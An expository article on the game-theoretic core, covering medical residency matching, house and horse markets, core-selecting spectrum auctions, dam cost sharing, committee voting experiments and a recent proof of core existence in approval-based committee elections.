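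Checking pairs is no longer enough to establish stability when each doctor needs two jobs. In Britain, new doctors spent six months in medicine and six in surgery. Suppose doctors 1 and 2 work for one medical consultant and one surgeon, while doctors 3 and 4 work for another medical consultant and another surgeon. If the two groups of doctors swapped consultants, each doctor might get a much better job in one field and a slightly worse one in the other, and each consultant might get one much better doctor and one slightly worse one. All eight people would gain, but no pair need be willing to make only its part of the change, because every new pairing could be slightly worse for one of the two people in it.

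The American market shows why stability matters. Hospitals competed for students by hiring them earlier and earlier. By 1945, students typically accepted jobs almost two years before they graduated (Roth 2007, *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*). The medical schools then agreed to withhold information about students until a set date. Hospitals responded by demanding immediate answers, before students could find out what other offers they might get.

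In 1952 a central clearinghouse began using ranked lists from both sides to work out a match. Gale and Shapley published deferred acceptance ten years later, and Roth subsequently showed that the clearinghouse's method always gave the same result as the version in which hospitals propose. Participation was voluntary, but about 95% of American graduates took part until the mid-1970s.

Some British clearinghouses did much worse. In Newcastle, a computer multiplied each student's ranking of a consultant by that consultant's ranking of the student, and made the matches with the lowest products first. A student and consultant who ranked each other fourth had a product of 16, so the consultant might instead get a fifteenth choice who had ranked the consultant first, for a product of 15. Students and consultants were safer agreeing privately to list each other first. Shortly before Newcastle abandoned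 the scheme in 1981, up to 80% of entries named only a first choice.

Roth studied seven British schemes. Both of the stable ones survived, and three of the five unstable ones failed. *The Economist as Engineer* (Roth 2002) gives a longer list that includes North American schemes.

| Type of clearinghouse | Still in use | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 9 | 0 |
| Unstable | 2 | 5 |

One of the nine stable entries covers about 30 medical specialties, and another, for Canadian lawyers, had lapsed in British Columbia. If survival were unrelated to stability, there would be only about a 1 in 200 chance that all five failures would be among the seven unstable schemes. But the cases are not independent, since Cardiff adapted its scheme from Edinburgh's, and the markets also differed in other ways. The two unstable schemes that survived served the smallest British markets, each with graduates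 from a single medical school.

A laboratory experiment removes most of those differences. In *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*, Kagel and Roth had six people act as firms and six as workers, and charged them for matching early. After ten rounds without a clearinghouse, some groups got Edinburgh's stable method and others got Newcastle's. Over the next 15 rounds, early matching declined under Edinburgh's method but not under Newcastle's. Together with the field evidence, this makes a good case that stability helped the successful schemes survive.

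However, a clearinghouse has only the preferences people report, and Roth proved that no stable method can make honest reporting the best strategy for everyone. Suppose two men prefer different women, and each woman prefers the man who prefers the other woman. If the men propose, both women get their second choice. But if one woman claims she would rather stay single than marry her suitor, he proposes to the other woman, who drops her own suitor for him. The dropped man then proposes to the woman who lied, and she gets her first choice. Deferred acceptance does make honest reporting the best strategy for the proposing side, as long as each person on that side wants only one partner.

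When couples want two jobs in the same city, a market can have no stable match. In the 1990s about 1,000 of the more than 20,000 American applicants each year applied as couples. Roth and Elliott Peranson designed a new algorithm to handle such cases, and the American clearinghouse adopted it in 1997.

### Buying and swapping houses

Shapley and Shubik, in *The Assignment Game I*, a paper of 1971, added money to the matching problem. In their model, each seller owns one house and each buyer wants one. Suppose the people in a small market value the houses as follows, in thousands of dollars:

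| House | Its owner | Buyer P | Buyer Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 260 | 240 |
| 2 | 250 | 330 | 280 |

If P buys house 2 and Q buys house 1, the gains are 80 and 40, or 120 in total. The other way round, the total would be only 90.

A coalition can do no better than to divide into buyer–seller pairs, so only the pairs matter. Let u₁ and u₂ be the owners' profits and v_P and v_Q the buyers'. The core consists of the solutions to this problem:

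minimise u₁ + u₂ + v_P + v_Q, subject to

u₁ + v_P ≥ 60, u₁ + v_Q ≥ 40, u₂ + v_P ≥ 80 and u₂ + v_Q ≥ 30,

with no profit below zero. This is the dual of the problem of finding the best match, so its minimum is 120, exactly what the four people can earn together. A core division therefore always exists, and finding one takes four conditions here, although there are 15 coalitions.

Each owner's profit determines a price. House 1 must cost between 200 and 240. House 2 must cost at least 250, and between 40 and 70 more than house 1. P thinks house 2 is worth 70 more than house 1, so P will choose it if the difference in price is no greater than that. Q thinks it is worth only 40 more, so Q will choose house 1 if the difference is at least 40. The core and the competitive outcomes are the same here with just four traders, whereas exchange economies only approach competitive prices as they grow.

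The price range can be narrow even in a fairly small market. Shapley and Shubik apply the model to an old example in which eight people are selling identical horses and ten people each want to buy one. The 18 traders can form 262,143 coalitions but only 80 buyer–seller pairs. In the core, five horses change hands, all at one price between 21 and 21.50 dollars.

A buyer who would pay up to 21 dollars but never gets a horse sets the lower limit on the price. If this buyer left, the price could fall to 20 dollars, so the sellers have reason to pay the buyer to stay. Yet the buyer receives nothing in the core. Shapley and Shubik conclude that the core is not a satisfactory basis for a theory of bargaining, because it reflects what coalitions can do but not what they can prevent.

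Vazirani (2024), in *Equitable Core Imputations via a New Adaptation of The Primal-Dual Framework*, treats fairness to individuals as a separate criterion for choosing among core divisions. Nobody can earn anything alone in this kind of market, so core membership guarantees nothing to any particular individual.

In 1974, Shapley and Herbert Scarf studied a market without money in which each person owns one house and ranks all the houses. To find a core outcome, everyone points to the owner of their favourite house, possibly themselves. Some people must then form a circle, with each pointing to the next. Each person in the circle takes the house of the person they point to and leaves, and the others repeat the procedure with the remaining houses.

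Those who leave first each get their favourite house, so none of them would join a blocking coalition. Without them, the next group cannot do any better, and the same is true of every later group, so no coalition can block the result.

Suppose ten owners each want only the next owner's house, with the tenth wanting the first's. Nobody can gain unless all ten trade, so checking pairs is not enough in this market. One can test an allocation by drawing an arrow from each person to the owner of every house that person prefers to the one they would receive. A coalition can block the allocation exactly when some of these arrows form a loop, and n people have at most n² arrows.

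### Package auctions

Governments often sell radio licences to companies that want several together. Suppose a regulator is selling an eastern and a western licence. In an example from *Core-Selecting Auctions with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel and Baranov, 2010), one local company bids 6 for East, another bids 8 for West, and a national company that has no use for one licence alone bids 10 for the pair. The local companies win because their bids total 14.

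In a Vickrey auction, each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value the other bidders get. Without the eastern company, the others would get licences worth 10 to them instead of one worth 8, so the eastern company pays 2. By the same reasoning, the western company pays 10 − 6 = 4. A winner's own bid does not affect its price, and no company can do better than by bidding what the licence is worth to it.

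But the regulator receives only 6, and the national company offered 10. The two could agree on a price of 8 and both be better off, so they can block the result.

Vickrey auctions can also reward collusion between companies that should lose. Suppose the licences are worth only 2 each to the local companies. If both bid 10, they win and pay nothing, because either bid alone matches the national company's. One company could do the same by posing as two bidders.

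These problems arise because the national company wants the licences as a package. When licences are substitutes, meaning a company that wants one still wants it if the price of another goes up, the Vickrey outcome is always in the core.

Core-selecting auctions choose the same winners but charge them enough to prevent blocking if the bids are honest. The local companies must pay at least 10 between them, and neither can pay more than it bid. Ausubel and Baranov compare several ways of setting the payments.

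| Payment rule | East pays | West pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Core payments nearest to Vickrey | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Automatic bidding in small steps | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Bids reduced in proportion | 4.29 | 5.71 | 10 |
| Winners pay their bids | 6 | 8 | 14 |

All the rules except Vickrey's give a core outcome. Day and Milgrom (2008), in *Core-selecting package auctions*, favoured charging the lowest total the core allows, because no core-selecting rule gives bidders a stronger incentive to be honest. They also argued that under this pricing, extra bidders or higher bids never reduce the seller's revenue. Lamy (2010), in a comment on the paper, showed that this can fail when there are three or more goods.

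With many bidders, a regulator can calculate the payments by constraint generation, which adds coalitions only as needed. In *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025) list nine countries that have used core-selecting auctions to sell spectrum, including Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United Kingdom. These sales have raised many billions of dollars. The US Federal Aviation Administration planned to sell landing slots at New York's airports in the same way, but a lawsuit by the airlines stopped the sale.

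### Would the companies bid honestly?

If the auction charges the core payments nearest to the Vickrey payments, the eastern company can lower its price from 4 to 3 by bidding 4 instead of 6. It still wins, and the western company's price rises from 6 to 7. Each local company would like the other to pay more of the 10 needed to beat the national company. But if one bids 4 and the other 5, they lose, and the licences go to a company that values them at 10 instead of two that together value them at 14.

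The outcome is then in the core for the bids but not for the companies' true values. In *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions*, Goeree and Lien (2016) proved that this problem has no general solution. They assumed that bidders' values are independent and that everyone bids in their own best interest given what they know. Under these assumptions, if an auction always produces a core outcome for the true values, every bidder must earn the same profit as in a Vickrey auction.

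The proof combines two facts. First, a bidder's Vickrey profit is the most it can earn in any core outcome. Second, if a bidder with no use for the goods earns nothing, any auction that always gives the goods to those who value them most must give bidders the same profits on average as a Vickrey auction. A profit that never exceeds the Vickrey profit but equals it on average must equal it almost always. So if the Vickrey outcome is outside the core, no auction can guarantee a core outcome.

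Ausubel and Baranov compared the Vickrey auction with core-selecting auctions in a model with two local bidders and one national bidder. The Vickrey auction raised 9% more revenue than the best core-selecting auction they considered, and was more efficient, when the local bidders' values were independent. When those values were identical, a core-selecting auction raised 33% more than the Vickrey auction and was just as efficient. They think bidders' values are likely to be closely related in spectrum sales, which favours core-selecting rules. But their model has only three bidders, so it is weak evidence about a sale with dozens of licences.

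Prasad and colleagues suggest using what the regulator already knows. Suppose the regulator is sure that East is worth at least 4 to the first company and West at least 6 to the second. It can charge them 4 and 6, which add up to the 10 that the core requires. Neither price depends on the company's own bid, so neither company gains by lying. If the regulator could be sure only of 3 and 5, the same method would bring in only 8. Prasad and colleagues would then increase the payments enough to reach the core, which brings back some incentive to misreport.

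Even if bidders shade their bids, under a core-selecting rule no losing company can point to its bid and complain to the regulator that it offered more for the same licences. In the American auction of 2017, by contrast, some winners paid nothing for their licences although losers had made competitive bids.

### Dividing the cost of a dam

When people share the cost of a project, the core has a simple meaning. As before, c(S) is the cheapest way of serving the members of S by themselves, but xᵢ is now what player i pays. A division is in the core if the payments add up to c(N) and

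x(S) ≤ c(S), for every coalition S.

In a core allocation of shared costs, no group pays more than its stand-alone cost, so no group pays less than the cost it adds. If everyone outside a group S pays at most c(N∖S), S must pay at least c(N) − c(N∖S), so nobody else subsidises it.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, which the American government set up in 1933, had to divide the cost of its dams among navigation, flood control and electric power. Joseph Ransmeier published a study of the problem in 1942, and Philip Straffin and James Heaney later analysed the figures as a cooperative game.

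| Purposes served | Cost (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Navigation | 163.5 |
| Flood control | 140.8 |
| Power | 250.1 |
| Navigation and flood control | 301.6 |
| Navigation and power | 378.8 |
| Flood control and power | 367.4 |
| All three | 412.6 |

Three separate systems would have cost 554.4 million dollars, so the joint system saved about 142 million. The cost of adding each purpose to a system that serves the other two is 45.2 million for navigation, 33.8 million for flood control and 111 million for power.

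One traditional method charges each purpose the cost it adds to a system built for the other two, which covers 190 million. It then divides the other 222.6 million in proportion to how much more than that added cost each purpose would pay on its own. Navigation would pay about 117.5 million in total, flood control 99.2 million and power 196 million. This division is in the core. For example, navigation and flood control together pay 216.6 million, less than the 301.6 million that a system for only those two would cost.

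An equal split of 137.5 million each is also in the core. When cooperation saves this much, the core rules out very few divisions, so the authority needs another principle to choose one. Young and colleagues compare this traditional method with simple proportional charges, the Shapley value and variants of the core in their study of the Swedish water project, and judge them all by common-sense principles of fairness.

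Two years before von Neumann and Morgenstern published their book, Ransmeier had already stated the core condition, arguing that no two or more purposes should pay more than an alternative project for those purposes would cost. Here the condition serves as a rule against charging electricity customers for barge navigation, rather than as a prediction, because a purpose such as flood control cannot withdraw from an agreement.

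### Telser's case for the core

The economist Lester Telser (1994) argues in *The Usefulness of Core Theory in Economics* that the core seems too abstract mainly because of how economists use it in general equilibrium theory. He recommends it for practical problems, especially in industrial organization, the study of how firms compete.

Suppose three merchants would each pay up to 50 to send a container. Two ships are available, each with room for two containers, and a voyage costs 60. Sending two containers on one ship creates a gain of 40, but a second voyage for the third container would lose 10. Any two merchants can therefore hire a ship and share 40, and all three together can get no more than that. The shipowners cannot keep any of the gain, because the owner of an idle ship would always offer a lower price. This is the majority game again, so the core is empty.

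Ordinary supply and demand has the same difficulty. At a price of 30 per container, which just covers the cost of a full ship, the merchants want three places, but full ships provide only two or four. Strong competition may then produce instability instead of a settled price.

Telser (1996), in *Competition and the Core*, considers how charging firms that trade outside a central market could restore the core. In the example, a charge of 13⅓ on any ship that trades outside the market would be enough. Two merchants could each pay 36⅔, which would cover the voyage and leave 13⅓ for the merchant whose container stays behind. This suggests that restricting competition can sometimes make a market work better, although shipowners would have an interest in exaggerating the need for restrictions.

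Few economists followed Telser, and the publisher of a later book of his describes core theory as "all but ignored by the mainstream". Most economists who study competition between firms now use noncooperative models, which specify what each firm can do and what it knows. They have good reasons. Competition law often forbids rival sellers to make binding agreements with one another. One firm's profits usually depend on what the others do, so a coalition may have no single worth. A noncooperative model can also predict a particular price where the core allows many prices or none.

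These objections are weaker when somebody designs the rules and the participants can make contracts, as in clearinghouses and auctions. Telser's claim that the core is practical has held up better there than in the study of ordinary industries. Economists who study these markets also need noncooperative models, because the core can show which matches or payments would last but not whether people will report their preferences honestly.

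Recent applied work by Prasad and colleagues on auctions, Bigi and colleagues on energy communities, and Grabisch and colleagues on environmental treaties also deals with agreements whose rules somebody has to design.

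## Majority rule and what committees do in experiments

A committee's decision applies to all its members, so a member usually can't turn it down and make another agreement with somebody else, as a hospital or a shipowner can. But a large enough group of members can replace the decision, and game theorists call such a group a winning coalition. Under majority rule, the winning coalitions are the groups with more than half the members.

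A winning coalition blocks a policy if all its members prefer some other policy. Under majority rule, the core therefore contains the policies that no other policy could defeat in a vote.

### One issue and two

Suppose a committee of five is setting a budget. The members' ideal budgets are 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90, and each wants a budget as close as possible to their own ideal. The middle member's ideal, 40, is the only budget in the core. Three members would vote against any increase from 40, and three would vote against any cut. The economist Duncan Black described this result, the median voter theorem, in the 1940s.

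Now suppose the committee must set two budgets, one for roads and one for parks. The members' ideal points, with the roads budget first, are (20, 50) for A, (90, 50) for B, (50, 10) for C, (50, 80) for D and (50, 50) for E. Again, each member wants the decision as close as possible to their ideal point.

E's ideal point is in the core. It lies on the straight line between A's and B's, so a move that brings the decision closer to A's ideal takes it further from B's. The same is true of C and D. E opposes every move, so no proposal can get more than two votes.

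Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a core policy needs this kind of symmetry. Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, gives the condition for an odd number of members who have different ideal points and care only about how far a policy is from their own. A core policy must be one member's ideal point, and the other members must form pairs whose ideal points lie in opposite directions from it.

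A small change can break the symmetry. If A's ideal parks budget rises from 50 to 60, the distances are as follows:

| Member | Ideal point | From (50, 50) | From (51, 55) | From (52, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (20, 60) | 31.6 | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| B | (90, 50) | 40.0 | 39.3 | 38.0 |
| C | (50, 10) | 40.0 | 45.0 | 40.05 |
| D | (50, 80) | 30.0 | 25.0 | 30.1 |
| E | (50, 50) | 0 | 5.1 | 2.0 |

A, B and D prefer (51, 55) to (50, 50). B, C and E prefer (52, 50) to (51, 55). Everyone except B prefers (50, 50) to (52, 50), so the committee ends up back where it started. No other policy meets Plott's condition either, so the core is empty.

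Ideal points rarely pair up this exactly, so with two or more issues the core is usually empty. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, when members prefer policies closer to their ideal points and the core is empty, some series of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. Many people took this to mean that majority rule could produce any outcome.

### The Nakamura number

A voting rule's Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. In a three-member committee under majority rule, any two winning coalitions share a member, but nobody belongs to all three pairs, so the number is 3. It is also 3 for larger committees, except those with four members, where it is 4.

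Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 that a finite list of options has a nonempty core, whatever the members' rankings, exactly when the number of options is smaller than the Nakamura number. If the core of such a list were empty, every option would lose to another, so some of the options would form a cycle. A winning coalition would support each step, and because the cycle has fewer steps than the Nakamura number, these coalitions would share a member. That member would have to prefer each option to the next all the way round the cycle, which no consistent ranking allows.

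Majority rule guarantees a nonempty core only when there are two options. With three options, member 1 might rank them a, b, c, while member 2 ranks them b, c, a and member 3 ranks them c, a, b. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, so the core is empty.

A stricter voting rule can guarantee a core when there are more options to choose from. If a change needs four votes out of five, each winning coalition leaves out at most one member, so it takes at least five winning coalitions to have no member common to all of them. The Nakamura number is therefore five, and a core exists for any list of up to four options. If some member has a veto, the Nakamura number is infinite and that member's favourite option is always in the core.

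A related theorem covers budgets and other policies that can vary continuously. If preferences are continuous and convex and the range of possible policies is closed and bounded, a core exists whenever the number of issues is at most the Nakamura number minus 2. That limit is one issue under majority rule, as in the median voter theorem, and three under the four-out-of-five rule. This stability can also make a bad policy hard to replace.

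### Fiorina and Plott's committees

Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, tested whether real groups choose core policies. They had 65 committees of five people each choose a point on a blackboard covered with a fine grid. Each member's payment depended on how close the chosen point was to that member's ideal point.

Each committee started from a point that paid everyone badly. Any member could propose another point, which replaced the current one if a majority voted for it. This continued until a majority voted to adjourn. Members could usually discuss the proposals, but they could not hold side meetings or reveal how much money they stood to make. In some committees, the experimenters restricted discussion or offered much smaller payments.

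The first two series of committees had a core. Palfrey reports that 7 of the 40 committees in the first series and 3 of the 10 in the second chose it exactly. Most of the others came close. In the second series, the core was (61, 69) and the average decision was (60, 72). Fiorina and Plott compared the core with 15 other theories, and the core predicted decisions best. Decisions were more scattered when the payments were small.

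For the third series, Fiorina and Plott reused the ideal points from the first series but moved one slightly, which left the core empty. The decisions still clustered in much the same way. They varied less than half as much as those of the low-paid committees in the first series, which had a core.

If decisions barely change when the core disappears, the core's existence may not explain their stability. Decisions may change little because the gains from blocking are small. In the example with roads and parks, no proposal can bring three members even half a unit closer to their ideals than (50, 50) does.

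Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein developed this idea in 1990. In their theory, a majority replaces a policy only if each of its members gains more than a threshold amount. The set of stable policies grows or shrinks gradually as preferences change. It also shrinks when payments rise, because the same change in policy is worth more money. This fits the smaller scatter of outcomes in the well-paid committees.

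### Changing the rules

Later experiments found similar clustering in committees of 23 to 45 people and in committees that voted on one issue at a time. Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules*, studied committees in which one member could keep proposals from coming to a vote. Every blocking coalition then had to include that member, so the core grew from a point to a line running from the old core to that member's ideal point. The committees' decisions shifted with the core. This is better evidence for the core than clustering alone, because the theory correctly predicted how changing the procedure would change the decisions.

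The power to end the meeting also affects the results. Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2020), in *Stopping rules for majority voting*, reused two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of ideal points. Ending after a fixed time gave much the same results as voting to adjourn. If the chair decided when to stop, the results were better for the chair, and the voting could last more than three times as many rounds.

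Fiorina and Plott warned that members might behave differently if a decision was one stage in a longer relationship (quoted by Hersch and Houser in *From Models to Experiments; James Buchanan and Charles Plott*). *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) supports the warning. In that experiment, committees with fixed preferences made a series of decisions, which moved away from the core over time. Again, it made no noticeable difference whether the core was empty.

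### Fairness

Committees may also choose a core policy because it is fair. In 1978, Mark Isaac and Plott found that three-person committees usually chose the core from a short list of options. Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller pointed out that the core option gave everyone a reasonable payment. In 1984 they designed a committee in which the core and the fair option differed. Eight of ten groups chose the fair option and two chose the core.

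Salant and Goodstein disagreed that Eavey and Miller's result showed a concern for fairness. They estimated their threshold from a separate experiment and found that, at that level, the core and the fair option were the only stable outcomes in Eavey and Miller's game. But this does not explain why groups chose the fair option four times as often as the core, so fairness probably mattered.

Generosity can also misfire when people don't know one another's payments. Fiorina and Plott noticed that members often wrongly assumed everyone faced the same payment scale. Members with ideal points far from the centre would plead with the others to move towards them. If the others agreed, these members could earn considerably more than those who had taken pity on them.

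### Missed coalitions

McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook found failures that fairness could not explain. In *Some Experimental Ambiguities with Respect to the Core for Majority Rule Voting*, a 1979 paper, they describe committees of five that decided which of five bills to pass. The payments from two of the bills were:

| Member | Bill A | Bill B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| 2 | −2 | 10 | 8 |
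| 3 | 4 | −8 | −4 |
| 4 | −8 | 4 | −4 |
| 5 | −5 | −5 | −10 |

In the core outcome, neither of these bills passes. But members 1 and 2 can trade votes, so that bill A passes with the support of 1, 2 and 3, and bill B passes with the support of 1, 2 and 4. Members 3, 4 and 5, a majority, would all prefer to reject both bills, but the rules did not let a committee reopen a decision. Across this game and several variants, only 19 of 42 committees reached the core.

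McKelvey and Ordeshook then presented the same preferences as a list of 26 complete packages of bills, from which each committee had to choose one. All seven committees chose the core. People seem to have missed it before because they were making the decision piece by piece.

In another game with a single list of options, only about 60% of 30 committees chose the core. Seven of the other twelve chose option E. Only members 3, 4 and 5 together could replace E with the core option, A. Member 4 had little reason to look for this change, having ranked both options low. Member 3 liked A best, but might have feared that proposing it would start another round of changes. A was in fact stable, but most of the other options could lose to one another in a cycle.

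Surprisingly, committees chose the core more often when members could not see one another's rankings (75% of the time) than when they had full information (43%). McKelvey and Ordeshook suggest that having to ask about other people's preferences made members consider more of the options. Thirty committees are too few to be confident of this. Still, five people can form only ten three-person majorities, so groups can evidently miss a blocking coalition even when there are few coalitions to check.

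### Who can talk to whom

Communication matters in a different way when players can make side payments. If one player can share 100 with either of two others, the core gives the first player everything, as it did the homeowner with two rival buyers. J. Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth used such a game in 1977 to study the effects of communication and information. The argument for the core assumes that the player left out can make a better offer and that the two weaker players do not agree to stop competing.

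In *How Communication Links Influence Coalition Bargaining*, Bolton, Chatterjee and McGinn (2003) varied who could talk to whom in a three-person negotiation. The restrictions strongly affected the results, though not always as theory predicted. They conclude that players with good alternatives should prefer public communication, which encourages others to bid for them, while players with weak alternatives do better when communication is restricted, especially if messages have to pass through them.

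Talk also changes how people divide money by majority vote, where the core is empty. Agranov and Tergiman (2014), in *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, let members exchange non-binding messages. These changed the division dramatically, although in theory they should have had no effect. In an experiment by Baron, Bowen and Nunnari, coalitions formed more often and lasted longer when members could talk. Private messages produced more bare majorities and fewer agreements that included everyone, perhaps because members can more easily plan to leave someone out when that person can't hear them.

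### Electing a committee by approval ballot

So far, a majority could decide everything. When voters elect a committee with several seats, we may instead want each group to control seats in proportion to its size.

In an approval election, each voter marks any number of candidates as acceptable and wants as many of them as possible to win. If n voters are filling k seats, a group can claim one seat for every n/k members. A group S blocks a committee W if there is a list of candidates T such that

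|S| ≥ |T| × n/k,

and every member of S approves more candidates in T than in W. Members count only the candidates on the group's own list, as if nobody else filled the remaining seats.

For example, suppose four equal blocs of voters are filling eight seats, so each bloc can claim two. Blocs 1 and 2 approve candidates A and B. Bloc 1 also approves C, and bloc 2 also approves D. Blocs 3 and 4 approve the same six other candidates. If A, B and those six win, each voter in blocs 1 and 2 gets two approved winners. Together the two blocs can claim four seats, and choosing A, B, C and D would give each of their voters three approved winners, so they block this committee.

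The committee becomes stable if C replaces one of the six other candidates. Bloc 1 then has every candidate it wants. To do better, Bloc 2 would need A, B and D, but it can claim only two seats by itself. Blocs 3 and 4 each approve of five winners, and together they can claim only four seats.

Haris Aziz, Markus Brill and others proposed this version of the core in 2016. For ten years, nobody knew whether every approval election had a stable committee. Peters (2025) proved in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* that one exists when there are at most 8 seats or at most 15 candidates. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025) turned the search for a counterexample into an optimisation problem that a computer could work on. In May 2026, Becker, Greger and Peters proved in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* that a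 stable committee exists when voters cast at most seven different ballots. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) extended this to any election with eight voters.

In September 2026 Becker, Greger and Peters settled the question in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* by proving that a stable committee always exists. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long session with the three researchers, who had first looked for an approximate result. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem.

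### The proof

The proof gives every voter an imaginary budget of 1, to divide between the winners they approve and an amount they keep. A seat costs n/k. The payments must meet three conditions:

- Nobody pays any winner more than they keep.
- No winner receives more than the price of a seat.
- The supporters of each losing candidate keep less than the price of a seat between them.

If we treat each bloc in the example as one voter, a seat costs ½. These payments show that the second committee is stable:

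| Bloc | To A | To B | To C | To each of the other five winners | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ⅙ | ⅙ |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ⅙ | ⅙ |

Such payments rule out blocking. Suppose a group could block with its own list, and let each member pay the approved candidates on it. The member pays current winners the same as before and pays each new candidate the amount previously kept. Each approved winner missing from the list is matched by a different new approved candidate who receives at least as much, and at least one more new candidate receives the amount kept. Each member therefore pays at least 1, so the total is at least the size of the group. But no candidate on the list gets more than the price of a seat, and the new ones get less, so the group is too small to claim all the seats on its list.

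The remaining step is to show that some committee always has such payments. Becker and colleagues choose the committee and the payments together, subject to the first two conditions, to maximise a score called harmonic entropy, which is higher when voters' budgets are spread evenly over many approved winners. If the third condition failed for some losing candidate, adding that candidate would raise the score by at least n/k. The committee would then have one member too many, but removing the right person would lower the score by at most n/(k + 1), which is less than the gain. The swap would therefore raise the score above its maximum, which is impossible.

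This argument adapts an older one for Proportional Approval Voting, a rule that the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895. Under that rule, a voter's first approved winner adds 1 to a committee's score, the second adds ½, the third ⅓, and so on. The rule gives both committees in the example the same score, although only one is stable.

A computer can find a stable committee in polynomial time by swapping members until no swap improves the score by more than a small amount. Deciding whether an arbitrary committee is in the core is co-NP-complete, but anyone can quickly check the payments, which are a short proof of stability. The graph games had no obvious proof of this kind. But the payments prove something slightly stronger than core membership, so a committee without them could still be in the core.

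The theorem depends on voters valuing all their approved candidates equally. Suppose six voters are filling three seats, so any two voters can claim one. The first three voters care only about candidates a, b and c, and their rankings form the cycle described earlier. The other three have the same kind of cycle over d, e and f. With only three seats, at least one group gets no more than one of its candidates. If the first group's only winner is a, voters 2 and 3 both prefer c and can claim a seat for c. The same happens with any other candidate in either group, so no committee is stable.
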